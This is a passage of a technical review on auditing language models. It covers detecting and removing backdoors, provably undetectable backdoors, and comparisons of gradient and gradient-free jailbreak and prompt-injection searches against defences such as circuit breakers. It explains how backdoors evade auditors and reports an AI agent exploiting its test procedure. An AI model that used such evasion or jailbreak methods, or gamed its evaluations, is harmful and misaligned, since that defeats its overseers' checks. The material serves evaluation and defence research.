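Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, introduced in September 2026, requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary text, but it sees no examples of the trigger and so does not learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

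s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where the sum runs over the layers and h is the activation at the last token of prompt x. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different topic. One suspect model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed an obsession with the series, but not when a user merely mentioned it. The groups' average difference, measured by the direction score, was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, at about 0.0040, and a group about obsession with fictional series in general was 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but the two topics together suggest it.

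Across eight models with backdoors, prompts that contained the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The weakest result came from a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a policy position. Prompts that nearly matched this trigger still scored 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Activations can therefore reveal partial progress towards a trigger even when the behaviour appears only with the full trigger.

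The method uses gradients to train the copy, not to search for prompts. The score changes smoothly with the embeddings, so a search such as EPO could in principle try to maximise it. Haselhorst and colleagues instead propose, as a next step, having a language model write new prompts based on the highest-scoring ones, but they have not tested this.

Arbitrary passwords remain a problem because they have no related topics. Prompts containing the password scored very high, but nearby prompts gave little help in finding it. Some of the 518 groups were written to be close to the triggers, because the researchers expected any large collection of prompts to include such topics. An auditor whose collection lacked them would have fewer clues.

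Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the public model, as an attacker might do to avoid detection. The Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to between 9th and 86th out of 518, depending on the settings. However, the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, compared with 100% before. They tried this with only one backdoor, and all the models they tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

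### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Better scores or more computation might overcome the failures so far. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search.

Their construction uses digital signatures, which let people prove that a message came from them. The signer has a secret key that produces a signature σ for any message m. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. The attacker starts with an ordinary classifier f and builds a new one, g:

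g(m, σ) = the attacker's chosen output, if σ is a valid signature of m
g(m, σ) = f(m, σ), otherwise

The backdoored classifier treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The attacker has the secret key, so they can sign any message and control the output. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. An efficient search that found such an input would therefore break the signature scheme.

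An auditor who has all the weights still cannot feasibly find the trigger. If a model recognises an ordinary password, someone who fully understood its weights might be able to read the password from them. But the backdoored classifier contains only the public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. A search also cannot make partial progress, because the check rejects a signature with one wrong bit just as it rejects a random string. If forging a signature takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a computer that makes a billion attempts a second would need about 10²² years.

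Even an auditor who obtains examples of signed inputs cannot sign a new one. An attacker can also protect the backdoor from fine-tuning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but the gradient with respect to all its weights is zero, whatever the loss. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged. An auditor would notice if an entire model could not learn, but an attacker could protect only the part that checks signatures.

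The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the attacker can build the signature check into the model, and that the auditor's computing power is limited. It covers only inputs on which the two classifiers differ, so a search may still find harmful behaviour that the original model already had.

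The construction leaves the signature check visible in the weights, so an auditor might recognise it and reject the model without finding a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a second construction in which even an auditor with the full weights cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. They prove this for simple networks with one hidden layer of random features, under stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. This kind of backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees one altered input can learn how to alter others.

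These results concern classifiers, not the large language models that evaluators usually test. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. The backdoors in *ContextBench* and the competitions came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, which gives no cryptographic guarantee. Their triggers were hard to find because the gradients gave the search too little guidance.

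### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor may be able to make a trigger harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its method runs the suspect model on random inputs and combines the results, so the model never runs directly on an input that an attacker might have chosen.

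A program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs illustrates the idea. Suppose it works modulo 100, so only the last two digits count, and someone wants to add 7 and 5. They choose a random number, say 60, and use the program to calculate 7 + 60 = 67 and 5 − 60 = 45 (modulo 100). They then use it to add 67 and 45, which gives 112, or 12 modulo 100. The program never receives the original pair, so an error planted at 7 + 5 has no effect. All three calculations are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

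This works because addition has a simple structure that relates the sum of one pair of numbers to the sums of others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the task, not the suspect model, so an attacker cannot violate it by building a cleverer backdoor. But nobody has shown that open-ended conversation has such a structure.

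A simpler defence adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

The evidence for language models is experimental. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) plants additional backdoors with known triggers, which draws the model's internal representations of known and unknown backdoors together. Fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers then weakens the unknown backdoor too. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original.

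The researchers could measure that 4.41% because they had the triggers for the backdoors they were treating as unknown. An auditor with a suspect model doesn't have the triggers and so cannot check directly whether the treatment has worked. Partly for this reason, Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. In their view, defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that nothing remains.

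## Do methods without gradients find worse behaviour?

An evaluator can search for harmful behaviour without gradients even when a model's weights are private. If such searches also find more harmful behaviour than gradient-based ones, developers have less reason to give outsiders access to gradients, and evaluators who have that access have less reason to spend days running GCG.

Random search replaces a few tokens at random, measures the score again and keeps the change if the score has improved. In a tree search, one language model writes several inputs and a second judges the target model's responses. The first model then revises the most promising inputs and drops the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses an attacking language model, but updates that model's weights so that it writes successful inputs more often. Human testers try ideas by hand and adapt them to the target model's replies.

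Random search usually needs the model's output probabilities, because a single swap rarely changes the text of a reply. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, showed that the search can work from text alone. They asked a model to compare two inputs, and its answers were accurate enough to decide which one to keep. Asking it to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 was too coarse to guide a search, because it mostly answered 0, 5 or 95.

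### Random swaps in place of gradient-chosen ones

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, measured how much using the gradient this way matters by comparing GCG with a version that chose swaps at random. Both versions started from the same random string and computed the exact loss of 512 swaps at each of 500 steps. The task was to find text that, planted in material the model reads, would make it write one particular word instead of following the user's instruction.

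Over 50 examples, the two versions reached almost the same loss. The gap in single runs was often large in either direction (standard deviation 8.4), but it shrank as the researchers averaged more runs. After averaging, the mean difference was 0.2 in the gradient's favour (standard deviation 2.5), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 in its favour to 0.5 against it. A loss 0.9 lower makes the target word about 2.5 times as likely, so the test rules out a large average benefit from the gradient but not a modest one.

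Comparisons of success rates support the same conclusion. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, gave random search and GCG 250,000 loss evaluations each to find a 20-token string for Llama 2 7B. Random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a gap smaller than either figure's margin of error. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, while it worked as an agent with tools such as email. Random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-chosen swaps about 25%.

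The large number of tests per step may explain much of this. Suppose 1% of random swaps and 3% of the gradient's shortlisted swaps would lower the loss. With 32 tests per step, the chance of finding at least one improvement is 28% for random swaps and 62% for shortlisted ones. With 512 tests, it is over 99% for both. The gradient may still find larger improvements, but the random version rarely fails to find a swap that lowers the loss.

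Random search still depends on those exact tests. Ciosek and colleagues also tried random strings without any search, and these did much worse than a version of GCG wherever that version had any success.

Random search can look far better than GCG when it is combined with other improvements. The full method of Nurlanov and colleagues, RAILS, succeeded on 80% of requests in the same test on Llama 2. It adds a loss that ignores later target tokens until the model's most likely output matches the earlier ones, but removing this loss lowered the success rate only to 77%. Most of the gain came from testing many prompts at the end. RAILS picks 100 prompts from different stages of the search, has the model answer each one, and uses a classifier to find the prompts that produce harmful answers. GCG normally submits a single prompt chosen for its low loss. An evaluator could add the same selection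 step to GCG, because that step doesn't depend on how the search chose its swaps.

### Searches led by a language model

Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a tree search of the kind described above. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Each of the 80 test cases paired an ordinary task with a hostile instruction in material the agent would read. An attack counted as successful only if the software confirmed that the agent had carried out the hostile action, so a judge's errors could not inflate the final figures.

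The table gives success rates on Qwen3-4B for two versions of the test. In one, each search produced a text for a single test case. In the other, it produced the same text for all cases, developed using 18 pairs of tasks.

| Method | One text per case | One text for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Tree search with GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Tree search with GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |

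Tree search did almost twice as well as GCG when GPT-5 wrote the attacks, but less than half as well when GPT-5-mini wrote them and one text was used for all cases. The results therefore depend on the attacking model as much as on the search method.

GCG also tried far more prompts than the tree search. For each text, it tested 256 swaps in each of 800 steps, or 204,800 prompts. The tree search kept at most eight texts at a time, made three revisions of each and went five levels deep, so it tried no more than about 120. But GPT-5 wrote these revisions, and it could draw on a list of known strategies and the agent's responses to earlier attempts.

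The two methods also had different objectives. GCG optimized for making the agent begin with a sentence agreeing to the hostile action, while the tree search used a judge's score, from 1 to 10, of the agent's actual response. The scores were only a rough guide, since just 52% of the attacks the judge predicted would work on Qwen3-4B did. Even so, the judge could give credit for any kind of partial progress towards the hostile action, while GCG's loss depended only on the one sentence.

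Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful ... Attacks*, compared GCG with an attacker model that they trained using a close relative of reinforcement learning. The attacker wrote many prompts for each request, and they trained it towards those that drew more harmful answers. They allowed each method 512 answers per request from the model under test. The table gives success rates on the 60 requests used to train the attacker.

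| Model under test | GCG | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to resist changes to its activations | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 62% |

The methods performed about equally on the smaller Qwen model, but only the trained attacker did well against the two defences. On 40 new requests, it succeeded on 72% against circuit breakers while GCG again succeeded on none, so the attacker's advantage was not due to memorising the training requests.

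Part of GCG's failure probably comes from its objective. In the REINFORCE experiments, a better target opening and a score based on the model's real answers raised GCG's success against circuit breakers from 2% to 48%. The attacker's figures are also too high, because it trained on scores from the same judge that graded the final test. One of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and found that automatic judges had overstated success by up to 213%, or about three times the corrected rate. The correction was especially large for circuit breakers, though the attacker still clearly beat the untrained model it started from.

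### Twelve defences and 500 people

The widest test of methods without gradients comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences, including protective prompts, extra training, separate filters and hidden checks. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences, mainly with reinforcement learning and a genetic search in which a language model proposed the changes. They describe gradient attacks on text as "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

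They chose for each defence the attack they expected to work best and set no limit on computation, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. On one defence, a protective prompt, they reported both kinds of attack, and gradients succeeded on 96% of requests and reinforcement learning on 98%. Gradient attacks can therefore be very effective, but an evaluator who relies on them alone could miss weaknesses that other methods find easily.

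People did better still in an online competition run by Nasr and colleagues, where more than 500 participants broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Because these are the combined results of a large group, they don't show how well one tester would do in the time that one search takes.

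### Do the strings work on other models?

Outsiders often attack a closed model by optimising a string on an open one and hoping it works on the closed one too. Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 of the test cases. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | One string per case | One string for all cases |
|---|---|---|
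| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The strings often worked on much larger models from the same family but almost never on GPT-5 or Claude. If a string fails to transfer, an evaluator learns little about the closed model, because a search with that model's own gradients might succeed. Tree search could query GPT-5 directly but still succeeded only about 5% of the time, so GPT-5 was evidently hard to attack with either method. The gap between the methods also reflects their different access to the model.

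Transfer between two models also depends on the direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that strings optimised on a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a Qwen model with weaker safety training than strings optimised on the Qwen model did on Llama. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on other requests to the same model. An evaluator who tests each string only on its own request would miss these successes.

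Methods without gradients have a practical advantage when the aim is transfer. A gradient gives a slope for each token in one model's vocabulary, so a search can't simply add up slopes from models with different tokenizers. Random search only needs the loss of the same text on each model, however each one divides it into tokens. RAILS, a random search by Nurlanov and colleagues, used several open models in this way and succeeded on 51% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 12.5% for GCG strings. On GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were much closer, at 22% and 19.5%. RAILS could try up to 20 prompts per request, and these closed models are now old.

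### How much better can gradient searches get?

The weak results for GCG may be due more to that particular algorithm, which dates from 2023, than to its use of gradients. *Claudini* tested this by having AI agents rewrite gradient-based search methods. The agents could read the code and results of 33 earlier methods, write a new version, run it with a fixed amount of computation and use the result to plan the next one.

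The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as safe. The agents developed their methods on one request, and the training loss in the table comes from that request. The test loss and success rate come from 40 others.

| Method | Success rate | Test loss | Training loss |
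|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method, second run | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agents' best method, first run | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

TAO had the lowest training loss but also the lowest success rate. The agents' methods did worse on the training request, but their performance dropped much less when the request changed. A method that does extremely well on one request may do badly on the next, so only the test loss is a useful guide to success here.

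In the first run, one agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the test procedure. It used strings longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds and started each search from the previous best string. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on other requests.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions planted in material it reads. The agents had never worked on this model or this task. They had developed their methods by searching for inputs that would make three smaller models produce randomly chosen sequences of tokens. Their two best methods made Meta-SecAlign-70B write the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method succeeded in 82%, even after an automatic tuning program had adjusted its settings.

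Nasr and colleagues defeated the same kind of defence 96% of the time without gradients. Their task was harder in one respect, because the agent had to carry out an action with its tools rather than just write a single word. The two results show that this kind of defence is weak against both kinds of search, but they don't show which search is better.

The improvement in *Claudini* came mostly from combining and tuning existing ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a training loss of 0.12 on the random sequences when it started from the full library, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. Earlier comparisons with the original GCG therefore probably underestimated gradient searches.

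The agents' work also showed that a method can do well on a test problem without searching better. The version with the lowest loss on the random sequences was one in which GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting input, a shortcut the earlier methods had missed. The shortcut solved the test problem without improving how the search chose its swaps, and on Meta-SecAlign-70B this version did worse than the best tuned earlier method.

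### Why the results differ

Gradient-based search suits tasks that require an exact word or sequence, because it can make small adjustments to individual tokens. Misleading an agent often takes a plausible story, which a language model can write in one go. But this pattern is not consistent even within AgentDojo, where GCG with one string for all cases did at least as well as tree search on the email and calendar tasks. When the goal was to activate an internal feature, EPO's gradient search beat GPT-4o almost every time.

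Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, found similar variation in very small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Their method draws samples from the model once and then calculates which prompt should work, without running the model again. It clearly beat GCG on some combinations of model, goal and prompt length, but GCG matched or beat it on others.

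The score being optimised can matter more than the gradient. For the first phase of the search, Pandya and colleagues replaced the target loss with a score for how much of the model's attention falls on the planted instruction. With 25 adjustable tokens, this raised the success rate against a defended Llama 3 model from 32.5% to 57.5%. The second phase was ordinary GCG, so a poor score had been limiting the same search algorithm.

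Budgets are difficult to compare because a "step" can mean very different amounts of work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate the cost of running a model once as

C ≈ 2NL

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and L the number of tokens processed. In their version of GCG, a step tests 128 swaps and computes one gradient, which together cost about as much as 131 runs over 100 tokens. The model then writes an answer of about 250 tokens. An attack that puts the request into a ready-made template needs only the answer. One GCG step therefore takes about 50 times as much computation in the model under test as one template attempt, since (13,100 + 250) / 250 ≈ 53.

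This gap is wider for larger models. The next table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, that each method needed to succeed on half of the requests.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, while templates needed less than three times as much. GCG's computation grows with the model's size because it runs the model so often. Part of PAIR's computation goes to the language model that rewrites its prompts, and that model stays the same size. Most direct comparisons use models with fewer than 10 billion weights, where gradients take the least computation, so they may overstate how well GCG would do on a frontier model with the same computation.

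However, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for only ten steps, or 1,280 swaps, which is half of one per cent of a standard search. Their figures show how quickly each method finds its first successes, but not how well GCG would do in a longer search. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, GCG ran for 800 steps and still did worse than tree search with GPT-5, so short searches cannot explain all of GCG's bad results.

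Safety training can also make a model more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training on natural-language attacks. The extra training lowered the success rate of PAIR from 98% to 75% and of templates from 86% to 83%, but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%. An evaluator would therefore judge the new version safer if they used only PAIR, but less safe if they used only GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered ordinary language but not the odd strings that GCG finds.

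### What should a fair comparison hold fixed?

To find out whether gradients help, an evaluator should change only how the search chooses candidates, and keep the model, requests, starting points, permitted inputs, score and number of exact tests the same. The comparison by Pandya and colleagues does this, but comparing GCG with tree search also changes the score, the kind of text and what the attacker knows.

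Comparing whole methods is also useful, since evaluators have to choose between them, but the compute budget should then include the attacking model, the judge and any training, as well as runs of the model under test. Limbach and colleagues gave every method the same number of answers, which leaves out GCG's many loss evaluations and the compute used to train their attacker. That training matters less the more often an evaluator reuses the trained attacker. If training takes 1,000 units of compute and each later attack takes 1, while a fresh search takes 50 per request, the trained attacker uses less compute in total from the 21st request.

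Testing at one compute budget may not be enough, because the ranking can change with the budget. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' test with PAIR, the Qwen model with extra safety training was easier to break than the original at low budgets but harder at high ones. Plotting success against computation would show this reversal.

Each method should also receive the same amount of tuning, on requests outside the final test. In that test, each should have the same number of attempts and sampled answers. Otherwise a method that submits 20 prompts has an advantage over one that submits a single prompt, even if its search is no better. A judge that neither search used should score the answers.

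Most of these studies measure how often an attack succeeds, not how harmful the answers are, but Limbach and colleagues looked at the distribution of harm scores on Qwen2.5 7B. GCG's scores soon stopped rising, while the trained attacker's prompts kept drawing answers with higher scores. This is some evidence that a method without gradients through the target can find worse behaviour and not just more of it, although the scores came from the judge that the attacker had trained on.

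An evaluator who wants the worst case can use more than one search method. If one method breaks 45 of 100 requests and another breaks 24, the two together break between 45 and 69, depending on how many requests both break. Studies that report only the two totals leave out how many requests only the second method breaks, which is the figure an evaluator most needs to decide whether to run it as well.

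## What does a failed search show?

When a search finds no harmful input, either none exists among the permitted inputs or the search missed one. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran two early token searches, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training. Each search could place up to 30 tokens after a user's question. ARCA made Vicuna write a given toxic phrase in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. On GPT-2, which had no safety training, the rates were 84% and 16%. These results left open whether Vicuna was robust or only harder to search.

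How much a failure should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Let π be the evaluator's probability, before the search, that a harmful input exists, and let s be the chance that the search would find one if it did. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

Suppose that, before a search, there is a 50% chance that a successful attack on the model exists. If the search had a 10% chance of finding such an attack, its failure lowers the chance that one exists to 47%. If it had a 90% chance, its failure lowers it to 9%. But if the starting chance is 99%, failure of even the better search lowers it only to 91%. A starting point that high is reasonable for many language models, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they attacked.

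### Tests with a known solution

An evaluator can estimate s by running the search on problems known to have a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues designed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They keep all of the network except its last layer. Around each test image, they sample some points well inside the permitted range of changes and some on its boundary, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every sampled boundary point is an adversarial example for the new classifier, and a competent attack should find one. They also test about as many random points as the attack tries, to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find by chance.

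Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They compare a failed test to a flaw in a mathematical proof, which leaves the conclusion unsupported but not necessarily false.

Carlini and colleagues built a similar test for text by using brute force to find the solutions first. They took short passages from Wikipedia and put many token sequences in front of each one, sampling a million at random where there were too many to try. They recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. For example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama" after "Barack", but it may produce a closing bracket if the text before "Barack" opens one. They chose rare continuations like this, with a probability of about one in a million,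 as targets.

Every test had a harmless target and a known solution. The searches could control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. Carlini and colleagues also let them use more tokens than the known solution needed. The table gives the share of tests that each method solved.

| Tokens the search could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
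| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A new sample of a million random sequences would contain a solution about 63% of the time, which is higher than either method's success rate, though the two methods may have run the model far fewer times. With success rates this low, the failures on Vicuna provided very little evidence about Vicuna itself.

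Searches over images did much better. Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, all of which accept images and text. Starting from a random image, they used projected gradient descent to make each model begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time within 500 steps. These models convert an image into vectors that the language model processes much as it does token embeddings, so the result showed that some input vectors elicit toxic output. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that some text does too, and that a better search would find it. GCG's high success rate on Vicuna-7B supported the conjecture the same year.

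### Newer optimisers on known solutions

The 2023 figures are dated, but newer methods have faced comparable tests. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different search methods could recover a model's exact input from its output. The test used 10,000 random inputs of 1 to 10 tokens and TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. In one version of the task, the search received the model's scores for every possible next token, and in the other it received only 25 tokens of output text. All the search methods had similar computing time.

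| Method | Exact inputs recovered from scores | From text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

SODA is the method that Skapars and colleagues developed. Like GBDA, it searches through blends of tokens. It also shrinks the scores that set each token's weight towards zero at every step and periodically resets the search. Without the shrinking, it recovered only 20.0% of inputs, and without the resets 44.2%. (PIA searches over embeddings and then tries token swaps.)

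GCG's 11.8% shows that it can miss a solution that another gradient method finds with similar computing time. It doesn't measure how often GCG misses jailbreaks, because recovering an exact input is harder in one respect than finding a jailbreak. Only one input counts as correct, even though several inputs can produce the same output in the text-only version, so a search may find an input that produces the target output and still score zero.

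The success rate also depends on input length and on the model. SODA recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs to TinyStories-33M but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and no ten-token inputs. An evaluator who measures s on short inputs to a small model cannot assume that s is the same for 20-token strings on a large model.

More informative scores make the search easier. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover ten-token prompts from a model's last-layer activations. Their search can pass through points between tokens and selects real tokens only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it considered more candidate tokens in that last step, so most of its errors were near misses.

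Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on a public model with planted backdoors. In fewer than 1,000 steps, it found six triggers exactly as the model had learned them. By contrast, GCG's best run in the Trojan Detection Challenge recovered little more of the planted wording than random text would. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites that GCG result as a reason to doubt that such methods suit reliable audits, and suggests that the problem may get worse with larger models. SODA's preliminary result suggests that the choice of optimiser was part of the problem.

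Past success rates can make a failure more informative. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. If it finds nothing in that time, Skapars and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token input produces the output. Strictly, the 90% is the search's success rate, s, and the probability that an input exists also depends on the prior, π. They also note that a search may fail because no input exists, because the input has a different length, or because the search missed it.

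A known solution is most useful for testing a search when it resembles the one the evaluator fears. Africa and Holmes came close to this when they checked whether GCG could restore a behaviour that an English prompt was known to restore. A planted password would be a poor substitute for such a prompt, because a search may fail to find a password that gives no partial signal and still find ordinary jailbreaks easily. Solving the test by a shortcut, as GPT-5.5 did in *Claudini*, is also little evidence of how the search would do elsewhere.

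### Masked gradients

A search can fail even though harmful inputs exist, because a masked gradient gives it no useful direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They overcame six of the seven completely and one partially, usually by repairing the gradient.

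They describe three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps with no useful slope, such as rounding, or from numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the model or its input, so a single gradient may point the wrong way.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, which can make the slope too small or too large to use.

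Suppose a defence rounds a pixel's brightness x to the nearest 0.1 before a classifier reads it, and the score is 5 times the rounded value. At x = 0.43, the rounded value is 0.4, and a tiny change to x does not affect it, so the true slope is 0. Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding on the forward pass but treat it as returning x unchanged on the backward pass. The computed slope is then 5, so the search raises x, and once x passes 0.45 the rounded value jumps to 0.5. For defences that use randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws. For long chains of computation, they rewrite the problem in terms of other variables with more usable slopes.

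They also list five signs that a gradient may be masked.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer search is probably stuck at a local optimum |
| Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones | An attacker with more information should do at least as well |
| Attacks with no limit on the change sometimes fail | With no limit, an attack should be able to fool any classifier |
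| Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient misses | The gradient should guide the search better than chance |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | A larger set of changes includes the smaller one |

The absence of these signs does not prove that the gradient is good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside a network and concluded that the five signs do not cover every case (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*).

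The second sign is also less specific in language models than in image classifiers. Against circuit breakers, for example, an attacking model that used no gradients from its target did far better than GCG. That gap would suggest a masked gradient in an image classifier, but GCG can also fail because it has to jump between tokens or because its target text is a poor choice. GCG did much better against circuit breakers with a different objective, so the gradient was of some use.

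Circuit breakers also showed the third sign. Their developers reported that unrestricted searches over embeddings succeeded on 15.7% of requests for one model and 9.6% for another. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) found that the search was very sensitive to its step size. After a few simple changes, including a different optimiser and several sampled answers per attack, the success rate rose to 100% on both models. The original search was poorly tuned, which can produce the same signs as a masked gradient.

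True masking is more likely in compressed language models. Developers often quantise a model, rounding its weights and activations to a few possible values, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so a heavily quantised model can look resistant to gradient attacks. An attacker, or an evaluator with both versions, can instead compute the gradient on the full-precision model and use the resulting input on the compressed one.

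Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in image classifiers that read marks on ballots. The probability p of the correct answer was often so close to 1 that the computer stored it as exactly 1. The slope of the loss, −log p, with respect to that answer's score is p − 1, which is then 0, so an attack that tries to raise the loss has no gradient to follow. A modified loss avoided the problem. The usual jailbreak loss is less prone to it because the target text starts with a low probability, where p − 1 is close to −1.

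### Checks before trusting a failure

Each of the following checks tests a different reason why a search might have failed.

| Check | What success on the check helps to rule out, or what a second failure makes less likely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Planted solution | A faulty program or a generally weak search | Harder solutions, or solutions of another kind |
| Larger budget | A search that stopped too early | A local optimum that more steps do not escape |
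| Restarts | An unlucky starting point or path | Good starting points that are rare |
| Random-swap baseline | A gradient that is worse than chance | A poor objective that both versions share |
| Different objective | A score that did not reward the behaviour | Behaviour that neither score rewards |
| Gradient-free search | A weakness specific to gradients | Inputs that neither search can reach |

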